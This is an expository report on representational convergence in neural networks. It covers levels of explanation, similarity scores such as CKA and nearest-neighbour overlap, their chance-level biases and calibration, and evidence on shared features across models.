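# Representational convergence across neural networks as evidence that the task determines the solution

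## Representations, levels of explanation and the argument from convergence

Representational convergence is the tendency of neural networks to develop similar internal encodings of their inputs, even when their designs or training data differ. Researchers use "convergence" to mean either that separately trained networks have similar encodings or that networks become more similar as they grow more capable. Some researchers conclude more broadly that the problem, rather than the machinery that solves it, determines the internal workings of any system that solves it well. If they are right, a neuroscientist can learn about a brain from an artificial network that performs the same task, and an engineer who understands one network already knows something about others that solve the same problem.

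Language models with different designs can learn similar representations of numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several models of about 300 million adjustable parameters on the same 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text, only to predict the next token. One was a Transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, in which each position in a text draws directly on the positions before it. Another was a Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that reads the text in order and carries a running summary forward. Each model stores a list of values for every token, and each whole number from 0 to 999 is one token. Fu and colleagues put these thousand lists in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular waves. The results for both models had sharp peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, so the lists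 for 7, 17 and 27 had something in common. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a simple classifier that identified a number's last digit from its list scored 85 for the Transformer and 78 for the DeltaNet. For telling odd from even, it scored 96 and 95.

### Networks and their representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of values *h*, forms weighted sums of them and adds a constant to each, which gives *z* = *Wh* + *b*. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of *z*. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of the result is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The whole list is the layer's activation vector, which is the layer's representation of the input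 and a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the accuracy of next-word prediction. Training makes many small changes to the weights in the direction that improves this quantity. The weights start at random values, and the examples usually arrive in random order. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so two runs with different seeds start with different weights even if everything else about them is the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions of a training run by five entries: the data distribution, the training sample size, the model class, the objective and the training procedure. An experimenter can change any one of these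 and hold the others fixed.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows maps of one layer's representations at ten points in training for many seeds. Runs that differed only in the seed developed markedly different maps early on, and the differences lasted through training. The maps illustrate the seed's effect but do not measure it.

Different raw activations are weak evidence that two networks represent inputs differently. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the same input lands on different coordinates in each training run, so comparing two activation vectors entry by entry fails. The relations between inputs can still match, just as rotating a city map changes the coordinates of its streets but not the distances between them. Researchers therefore mostly compare networks by feeding both the same inputs and checking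 whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. This report uses "representational similarity" to mean how alike two networks' representations of the same inputs are. Many sources call this "alignment".

### Marr's levels and multiple realizability

Anyone who says that two systems work alike has to say at what level. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels in his book *Vision*, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

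At the computational level, Marr (1982) asked what a cash register does and why. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because shoppers expect certain things of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr held that these conditions define addition, but adding on a clock face with a thousand hours also satisfies them, so it takes further conditions to single out ordinary addition.

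The algorithmic level describes how a cash register adds, including the form in which it represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. It can represent thirty-seven as 37 in decimal or 100101 in binary. Both represent the same number, but powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal and powers of two are easier to recognize in binary. The steps can also vary, although most registers add the rightmost digits first and carry. The implementational level describes the physical parts. A register with gears, a register with transistors and a child with a pencil may all use the same carrying procedure.

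Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he wrote that the nature of a computation is "determined by the problem to be solved", that the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, and that the algorithm depends on both. In *Vision* he therefore advised starting from the problem. He argued that nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because feathers make sense only in light of aerodynamics.

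Marr's account of levels of explanation is an early form of the idea that the task determines the solution, but it doesn't go as far. Marr stressed that there is usually a wide choice of representation, and thought it inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same ones. For example, one kind of jumping spider checks whether the thing in front of it has a red V on its back, which marks a mate, while a housefly needs to know whether a surface is looming fast enough to land on. Most of the evidence on convergence concerns representations, which belong to the algorithmic level, where Marr expected the task to leave several options open.

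Multiple realizability is the possibility of achieving the same function by different internal means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces its place in the philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in pain although their brains differ, so pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. The standard analogy is with computers. No single physical process occurs in every machine that runs the "copy" command, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

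Two distinctions from the literature on multiple realization also apply to neural networks. The first is between multiple realization, which means that different realizers exist, and multiple realizability, which means only that they could. A survey of existing networks bears directly on multiple realization, but the claim that every capable system shares a solution also requires multiple realizability to be false. The second is between differences that matter to the function and those that don't. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, observed that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two ways of being a corkscrew, since the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale added that people often find multiple realization by describing the function coarsely and the brain finely. If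 they describe both in the same detail, much of the variety disappears. Conversely, too coarse a comparison can make two networks look alike by hiding their differences.

### Six grades of sameness

"The same" can mean at least six things when the objects are neural networks.

| Grade | What the two networks have in common | Level it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | They give the same answer to each input | Computational |
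| Same information available | A simple classifier can read the same facts about the input off both | Algorithmic, in part: what the representation holds, not what the network does with it |
| Same geometry or neighbourhoods | The distances between inputs match, or at least each input has the same nearest neighbours | Algorithmic: the form of the representation |
| Same individual features | Single neurons, or directions in activation space, track the same properties of the input | Algorithmic, and implementational where the match holds neuron by neuron |
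| Same algorithm | The networks reach their answers through the same intermediate steps | Algorithmic |
| Same weights up to relabelling | Renumbering the neurons within each layer makes the weights coincide | Implementational |

The grades are only roughly ordered. Networks with the same weights up to relabelling match on every other grade, but two networks can match on one intermediate grade and differ on an adjacent one.

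Networks with equal test scores can still give different outputs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment on twenty pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then went through the same final phase of training. In sixteen pairs, they reached matching accuracy, by a criterion fixed beforehand, within the first 10,000 updates of that phase. The networks in these pairs still gave different answers on about 3% of examples. A score measuring internal traces of their separate histories averaged 0.14 and never fell below 0.10, where zero would mean no trace.

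The number experiment shows that two networks can have similar Fourier spectra even when a classifier can read the last digit from only one of them. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. Its peak at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's, yet the classifier could not read the last digit any better than chance. The lists for numbers ending in 7 did share a component, but they varied so much for other reasons along the same directions that they overlapped with the lists for every other digit. Even a successful classifier is limited evidence. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that this method, called probing, reveals what information a network encodes but not how the network uses it.

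Two networks can share a geometry in stricter or looser senses, which Shi and colleagues rank by strength. In their example, all of one network's distances are stretched unevenly but keep their order, so every input keeps its nearest neighbours even though the distances no longer match the other network's.

Matching geometry also does not determine what each neuron does, because a rotation preserves every distance but can change every neuron's role. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) builds its analysis on this gap. It calls two layers "weakly" aligned if weighted sums plus constants turn one layer's activations into the other's, and "strongly" aligned if each unit in one has its own counterpart in the other, apart from order and scale. Matching units have to track the same property, not just rise and fall together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the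 example of detectors for fur texture and dogs' bodies, which would correlate highly across photographs but are importantly different features.

Two networks could share many features but combine them differently. Bereska and Gavves distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis, the claim that analogous features and circuits (features plus the weights that connect them) form across models and tasks. In the strong version, similar training produces the same features and circuits. In the weak version, the solutions follow the same principles, but the details vary with the random seed, the architecture and other settings.

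Two networks can have the same weights only if they share an architecture. Even then, a comparison of their weights has to allow for relabelled neurons, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which networks of one architecture, started from different random weights, arrived in the same region of possible weights once the researchers had allowed for such swaps.

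### Two senses of "task"

In the narrow sense, a task is the function a system has to compute, such as adding two numbers or naming the object in a photograph. In the broad sense, it also includes the distribution of the data, meaning which inputs occur and how often. For a supermarket cash register, the narrow task is addition and the broad task is adding supermarket prices. A large share of those prices may end in 99, so a register designed for them could have a shortcut that a register designed for addition in general would lack.

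Whether the periodic patterns in language models come from the task depends on which of the two senses of "task" is meant. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, and the counts alone have peaks at the same periods of 2, 5 and 10. These peaks are part of the task if the task is to predict this text, with its habits of writing numbers. If the task is arithmetic, or prediction in general, they are a fact about the text that the models happened to share. Fu and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared constraints from the data and from tokenization, the rule for cutting text into tokens. The tokenizer is a design choice and isn't part of the task in either sense.

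For language models, the senses of "task" are hard to separate. The function such a model has to compute gives the probability of each possible next token, and those probabilities are facts about a body of text, so the function cannot be specified without the text. The senses are easier to separate for addition and other formal problems, because their answers do not depend on who asks or how often.

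The training objective is distinct from the task in either sense. It is the score an engineer picks to get a network to perform the task. Two engineers who both want a network that tells dogs from cats can pick different objectives. One may train an image network on labelled photographs, while the other trains one without labels to recognise when two altered views come from the same picture.

### The argument

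With these terms in place, the argument from convergence runs as follows.

1. Capable networks that people trained separately have similar representations, and more capable networks are more similar.
2. The best explanation of this similarity is the problem the networks share: it has few good solutions, so any system that solves it well ends up close to one of them.
3. The problem therefore fixes what capable systems compute and how they represent it, whatever the systems consist of.
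4. The same holds for capable systems that nobody has built yet.

In that form, the argument doesn't specify the level of sameness or the meaning of "task". Some choices make it trivial. For example, two systems that both add correctly give the same sums by definition, so we don't need evidence from networks to conclude that their outputs are the same. The claim is substantive when it concerns available information, and gets progressively stronger for features, algorithms and weights.

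Proponents use the contravariance principle to argue that networks have similar representations because they solve the same problem. The principle states that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and that those solutions are more alike. Cao and Yamins (2021) introduced it in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, along with a "no-miracles" argument familiar from the philosophy of science, which holds that agreement nobody built in would be a miracle without a common explanation. Yamins and Nayebi have since turned a version of the principle into theorems about pairs of networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with no unnecessary parts. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

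Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, objectives and modalities are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to reach the best solution, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger. Only the first reason is about the problem, while the other two are about the system solving it, so it remains open whether the argument applies to capable systems of a quite different kind.

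Similarity between networks may have four explanations other than a shared task. Networks trained on the same or overlapping text and images may learn the same statistical quirks. Shared design and training may also be responsible, because most networks use a few architectures and closely related training procedures, which favour some solutions over others whatever the task. Researchers may have copied what works, so that the systems were not developed independently. Huh and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, together with the "hardware lottery", in which designs spread because they suit existing chips. Finally, the similarity may be an artefact of measurement, since factors such as the number of dimensions or the choice of layers can raise a score regardless of what the networks have in common.

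These explanations can all be true at once, and each may account for part of an observed similarity. Similarity that comes from shared data counts against the argument only if "task" is used in the narrow sense. In the broad sense, the data distribution is part of the task, so this similarity supports the argument.

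## How the similarity of two representations is measured

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than fifty scores for how similar two networks are, and notes that different scores can give substantially different results for the same pair. The strength of evidence for convergence therefore depends on how good the score is. It also depends on the value that two unrelated networks would get, which can be far from zero.

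To compute a score, a researcher feeds the same *n* inputs to both networks and records the activations of one layer in each. The first network's activations form an *n* × *d*ₓ table *X*, with one row per input and one column per unit. The second network's activations form an *n* × *d*ᵧ table *Y* in the same way.

### Why unit-by-unit comparison fails

Comparing two tables of activations entry by entry fails because each training run gives the same input different coordinates, and it is impossible if the layers have different widths. A network can also represent a property with one unit or spread it across many, and the next layer can often extract it equally well either way because it takes weighted sums of the units.

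A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues describe this as choosing a family of transformations, and treat two representations as equivalent if a transformation in the family turns one into the other. The smallest family in common use contains only reorderings of the units. A larger one adds rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between the representations of different inputs. An even larger one contains all invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. A good score stays the same under every transformation in the chosen family and changes under others.

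Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued for all invertible linear maps, since a linear layer placed afterwards could undo any of them. Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such maps. They also objected that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, some linear map will carry almost any set of *n* points exactly onto any other, so every pair of networks looks identical. Even ignoring rotations is sometimes too permissive, because some word representations have axes with fixed meanings, such as one that runs from "dark" to "bright", and rotation destroys those meanings.

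### Five common scores

In the formulas below, each column of *X* and *Y* has had its mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over *w*, *v* of corr(*Xw*, *Yv*)

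Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each of two layers such that the two sums are as correlated as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … or of their squares. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which a layer's activations barely vary.

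**Linear CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares overall similarity structure:

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

An equivalent way to calculate CKA starts with an *n*-by-*n* table for each network, containing the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. CKA is high when pairs with large inner products in one table also have large ones in the other. Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of closeness, which can give more weight to nearby inputs.

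Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, relate these two scores to what a linear readout could extract from each network. For a target that assigns one number to each input, they fit the best weighted sum of each network's units, with a penalty on large weights. They then multiply the two networks' predictions input by input and add up the products. If the targets are random and uncorrelated across inputs, the average of this sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is exactly linear CKA. If the penalty falls on the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the result is the average squared correlation from CCA. A high CKA therefore means that the two networks support similar readouts on average over arbitrary targets. Most of these targets are irrelevant to any task, so the readouts can still differ on the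 few that matter.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, which gives two lists of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers, and correlates the lists:

RSA = corr(rank of distances in *X*, rank of distances in *Y*)

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings with models, even though the two have no units in common. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who introduced it, measured the distance between two inputs by how poorly their activation patterns correlate. Others use Euclidean distance.

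**Procrustes distance** rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

*d* = min over rotations and reflections *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

A value of zero means a perfect match. If *Q* can only reorder units, the same formula tests whether individual units match, which is a much stricter requirement.

**The mutual nearest-neighbour score** uses only each input's closest companions. Let *N*ₓ(*i*) be the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in the first network and *N*ᵧ(*i*) the *k* nearest in the second:

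mKNN = average over *i* of |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

| Score | Changes to a layer that leave it the same | Grade of sameness |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map; shifts | Same information available, for a linear readout |
| Linear CKA | Reordering, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling; shifts | Same geometry, in its broad layout |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | As for linear CKA, plus any distortion that keeps the order of all distances | Same geometry, up to the order of distances |
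| Procrustes distance | Reordering, rotation, reflection; shifts; uniform rescaling only if the researcher first gives both tables the same overall size | Same geometry, including the distances themselves |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps each input's *k* nearest neighbours | Same neighbourhoods |

None of the five measures checks whether two networks have the same outputs, algorithm or weights. CCA is also narrower than a general test of whether two representations contain the same information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if, once you know either of them, the other gives you no more information about the input. This definition ignores geometry, so any two networks that give every input its own distinct vector satisfy it, however tangled the vectors are. A practical test therefore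 has to limit how complicated a readout may be, and CCA allows only weighted sums.

### A worked example

Suppose three networks each represent five items with a single unit, so each item's representation is a position on a line.

| Item | Network A | Nearest in A | Network B | Nearest in B | Network C | Nearest in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog | 1 | dog |
| dog | 1 | cat | 3 | wolf | 0 | cat |
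| wolf | 2.5 | dog | 4 | dog | −10 | dog |
| car | 7 | bus | 10 | bus | 12 | bus |
| bus | 9 | car | 11.5 | car | 13 | car |

For *k* = 1, the score is the share of items with the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Cat, wolf, car and bus each have the same nearest neighbour in A and B, but dog's is cat in A and wolf in B, so the score for A and B is 4/5 = 0.8. All five items have the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so the score for A and C is 1.

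Linear CKA ranks B as more similar to A than C is, the reverse of the nearest-neighbour ranking. With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions. It is 0.98 for A and B but only 0.58 for A and C, because C puts wolf far from the other animals.

### Width raises the score of unrelated networks

How much similarity a score of 0.8 indicates depends on what two unrelated networks would score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level can be large and can grow with the size of the networks.

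Suppose that *X* and *Y* contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA depends on the cross-covariance *C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*/(*n* − 1), which records how each unit of one network varies with each unit of the other. Every entry of *C* is zero on average. In any finite sample, though, an entry will come out slightly positive or slightly negative, and squaring makes both positive. The average squared entry is 1/(*n* − 1). The table has *d*ₓ*d*ᵧ entries, so

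expected ‖*C*‖² = *d*ₓ*d*ᵧ / (*n* − 1)

For two layers of 768 units and 1,024 inputs, this comes to about 577, although the networks have nothing in common.

The denominator of CKA grows too, but not by enough to cancel the effect. It contains each network's covariance with itself. For Gaussian (normally distributed) features, the *d* diagonal entries of this table have an average square of 1 + 2/(*n* − 1), and the *d*(*d* − 1) others have an average square of 1/(*n* − 1). These add up to *d*(*n* + *d*)/(*n* − 1). If both layers have width *d*, the chance level of linear CKA is therefore roughly

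[*d*² / (*n* − 1)] ÷ [*d*(*n* + *d*) / (*n* − 1)] = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for layers of 768 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. When *d* is much smaller than *n*, it is approximately *d*/*n*, the growth rate that Gröger and colleagues derive.

Random vectors with very many entries are nearly at right angles to one another. The table of inner products between a network's representations of the inputs therefore has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. Two such tables look alike whatever the networks compute.

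Real layers usually have lower chance levels than this, because their units are correlated and some vary much more than others. For correlated Gaussian features, the same calculation replaces *d* with the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. It equals *d* when all directions vary equally and is smaller otherwise. A layer with 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 100 would have a chance level of about 0.09 on 1,024 inputs instead of 0.8. The figures of 0.43 and 0.8 are therefore the highest chance levels that Gaussian features can have at those widths, and two models of the same width can have quite different chance levels.

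Width also inflates the score of networks that do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that each combine a common signal with their own noise. If the common signal accounts for half of each one's variance, the true CKA is 0.25, but with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA climbs towards 1 as the layers get wider.

The neighbour score is much less vulnerable. If the networks are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in one network are no more likely than the other inputs to be its neighbours in the second, so on average a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of them will match. This fraction does not depend on width. It is about 0.01 for *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, and 1/4 in the five-item example.

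In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the chance level of average CCA peaked when the number of units was about equal to the number of inputs and then fell, while that of RSA stayed near zero. The problem is therefore limited to some scores, but CKA, one of the most widely used, is among the worst affected.

### Depth gives more chances for a match

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers commonly compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the highest score. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks.

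The highest of many noisy numbers tends to exceed their average, and the more numbers there are, the larger the excess. If *M* is the number of layer pairs, μ their average chance score and σ a measure of how much the scores fluctuate, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum for unrelated networks is at most

μ + constant × σ × √(log *M*)

This is an upper limit because neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, so 1,600 comparisons offer fewer than 1,600 independent chances of a high score. Even so, deeper models can score higher simply because more pairs of layers are compared. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so both effects tend to make larger models seem more alike, as the convergence hypothesis predicts.

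Gröger and colleagues isolated the effect of depth with artificial "models" whose layers were tables of independent random numbers, with eight times as many columns as rows. By the formula above, a single pair of such layers would have a CKA of about 0.89. As the number of layers grew from 2 to 128, the highest score among the pairs rose further, although the layers were unrelated.

### Null calibration

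Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance level of each comparison directly. Their procedure works with any score:

1. Compute the statistic to be reported on the real data. If that is the maximum over all layer pairs, compute the maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the first network's response to one input is now paired with the second network's response to another. Recompute the whole statistic, including the search over layers, with the same shuffle applied to every layer. Repeat this a few hundred times.
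3. Put the real value and the shuffled values in order. For a 5% significance level, take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
4. Report max[(*s* − τ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − τ), 0], where *s* is the real value and *s*ₘₐₓ the highest possible one.

Raw similarity scores can be rescaled using a threshold computed by shuffling the correspondence between the two networks' representations. A perfect match stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. For example, with a threshold of 0.45, a raw CKA of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.27. Shuffling leaves each network's own geometry intact, so the threshold reflects the width and correlations of the actual layers.

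With five items, the score can be calibrated by hand, because there are only 120 ways to pair the items in network A with those in network B. The neighbour score is 1 for two of these pairings and 0.8 for another eight. The threshold is the score 95% of the way up the sorted list, which is the 114th value, 0.8. The real score for A and B is also 0.8, so its calibrated value is 0, because five items are too few to distinguish a score of 0.8 from chance. For A and C, the threshold is again 0.8, but the real score is 1 and its calibrated value is also 1.

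The search for the most similar pair of layers has to be repeated for each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with the networks' depth.

They tested the method on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. When the two representations were independent, raw scores rose with width, while calibrated ones stayed at zero. This held for Gaussian noise and for noise with more extreme values. The false-positive rate was at most about 5%, as intended. When the researchers added a common signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. For CKA, the results also closely matched those of a correction that other researchers had derived mathematically for that score alone. However, the method can report weak but real similarity as zero if it falls below the threshold.

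The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that if the networks are unrelated, the real pairing of inputs is statistically no different from a shuffled one. This assumption can fail when inputs come in groups. If a test set contains ten photographs of each of a hundred objects, the photographs of one object are not separate pieces of evidence. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the grouping, such as shuffling whole groups or shuffling only within them.

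Calibration also sets a low bar, because it only compares the measured similarity with that of unrelated representations. Two networks that had learned only to separate indoor from outdoor photographs would clear it easily. Calibration doesn't remove similarity that comes from the inputs themselves, either. If two photographs are nearly identical pixel by pixel, almost any network will place them close together, and shuffling will count this as genuine agreement. In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed a separate correction that uses regression to remove the effect of input similarity from CKA and RSA.

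Shi and colleagues object more directly to calibrating a maximum, pointing out that its chance level rises with the effective dimension of the layers. As models grow, the threshold can rise faster than the score, and calibration can then erase or even reverse a trend that is present at a fixed layer. This matters because calibration removed most of the apparent growth in CKA between image and language models but left the growth in the neighbour score. Comparing a layer chosen in advance, such as the middle or last one, avoids the problem but may miss the layers that match best.

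### Scores disagree, and none shows what a network uses

Similarity scores are hard to check because nobody knows the true similarity of two networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed an indirect check. Under a good score, two representations should differ more when simple classifiers trained on them differ more in performance. The paper compared three scores, and Procrustes distance did well overall.

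Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this idea to 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items). Some of their six tests compare the scores with differences in the networks' predictions. For the others, the researchers trained groups of networks differently, for example on correct or random labels, and checked whether each score rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. No score did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. A neighbour-overlap score close to the one defined above did best for images.

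In one test especially relevant to convergence, the researchers added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the right answer to varying degrees, so that some networks learned to rely on the clues and others didn't. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of these groups, CKA scored 1.00 for a ResNet18 image network. For BERT, a language model, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, CKA scored only 0.38, and the best of the 24 similarity measures reached 0.64. Two language models can therefore look alike on a popular measure while relying on different features of the text.

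The scores were also only loosely related to differences in accuracy. No correlation exceeded 0.42 among the three example networks that the researchers present in detail. The networks in that test differed only in their random seed, so their accuracies may have been too close for a strong correlation to appear.

A single similarity score can be hard to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that a cosine similarity of 0.95, which sounds almost perfect, corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Changing the representation of one input can strongly affect centered kernel alignment (CKA). In some language models, a few dimensions with unusually large values dominate any score based on cosines, and rescaling every dimension to the same variance can change the result.

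If the distances between inputs are the same in two networks up to a uniform rescaling, then RSA with Euclidean distance, linear CKA and the neighbour score will all be perfect. Otherwise, a higher value on one score doesn't guarantee a higher value on another, as the five items showed. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance implies that the best linear readouts from the two networks are similar. The reverse holds only when the representations occupy few effective dimensions.

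Like probing, all five scores use only the activations, so they can't show whether later layers use the structure that two networks have in common. Networks can also do the same thing with different geometry. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks of different designs solved the same task with similar step-by-step dynamics but different representational geometry. To find out whether a network can use another's representation, researchers have to intervene, for example by stitching the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other.

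## Matching single features and circuits across models

Two layers can represent inputs at similar distances from one another even if no neuron in one layer has a counterpart in the other. A finer test of convergence is to take a feature from one network, such as a detector for a particular shape, and look for it in others. If separately trained networks keep developing the same features and connecting them in the same way, they have more in common than those distances can show.

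### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative: features are the basic units, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The last claim is the universality hypothesis. Their main examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its curve detectors are neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Its high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and a smooth pattern on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

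Olah and colleagues gave detailed evidence that InceptionV1's curve detectors detect curves. They generated images that excite the neurons, and the images contained curves. When they rotated photographs, one detector stopped responding as the next became active. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, then set new weights by hand to follow the same method, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

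"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (Olah et al., 2020) gave much less evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form across models, than for its other claims. It showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported that a couple of low-level features had formed in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, rather than on ImageNet. The paper called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether most features are shared in this way. All four classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so their shared design could explain the shared features as well as a shared task could.

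Olah and colleagues also wrote that better evidence would require characterizing several features and showing that those same features, not just ones that correlate with them, form in many models. Researchers would then have to show that the same weights connect the features in each model. Most later studies have matched features by correlation or by direction, so the warning about correlated features applies to them.

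How far universality holds affects which interpretability research is worth doing. If it holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up the parts of each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared the second case to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles, so that studying cells in general might make little sense.

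### Convergent learning

The idea predates the name "universality". In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks closely modelled on AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were all between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then ran the validation images through each network and calculated how strongly each unit's activation correlated with that of every unit in the same layer of another network.

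Researchers paired units from different networks in two ways. One method matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared the same one. The other required one-to-one pairs and maximized their total correlation. Even with the first, more lenient method, the share of units that had a partner with a correlation above 0.5 was 83% in the first layer, 63% in the second, 37% in the third, 8% in the fourth and 25% in the fifth. Agreement was highest in the first layer, as expected, because almost any network trained on natural images learns simple edge filters there.

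A unit with no single counterpart may still correspond to a small group of units. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation in one network from a weighted sum of unit activations in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first two layers, these predictions were nearly as good as those that used every unit, though they used an average of only 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They concluded that the networks learn some of the same low-dimensional subspaces but use different axes within them. They compared only when units activate, so it remains unknown from this work whether later layers use matched units in the same way.

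### Neurons that recur across models

Features should be easiest to match between networks that differ only in their starting weights. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues compared eight vision models that differed more, having learned from labels, from captions, from unlabelled images or by generating images. The generators produced the test images, which the other models processed. The researchers correlated activations across images and positions within each image, and kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five closest matches. After they merged duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, including heads, hands, outlines and shading, which is few for networks with thousands of units. Six of the eight models had trained on ImageNet, so their data overlapped heavily even though their objectives differed.

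The researchers used the matches to control a generator by searching for an input that would make its matched neurons reproduce the activations a photograph had caused in another model. When they gave a generator of cat pictures a photograph of a dog, it produced a cat in the same pose. The matched neurons therefore carry corresponding information about what is where in the image. The experiment doesn't show that the other model uses its neurons in the same way as the generator.

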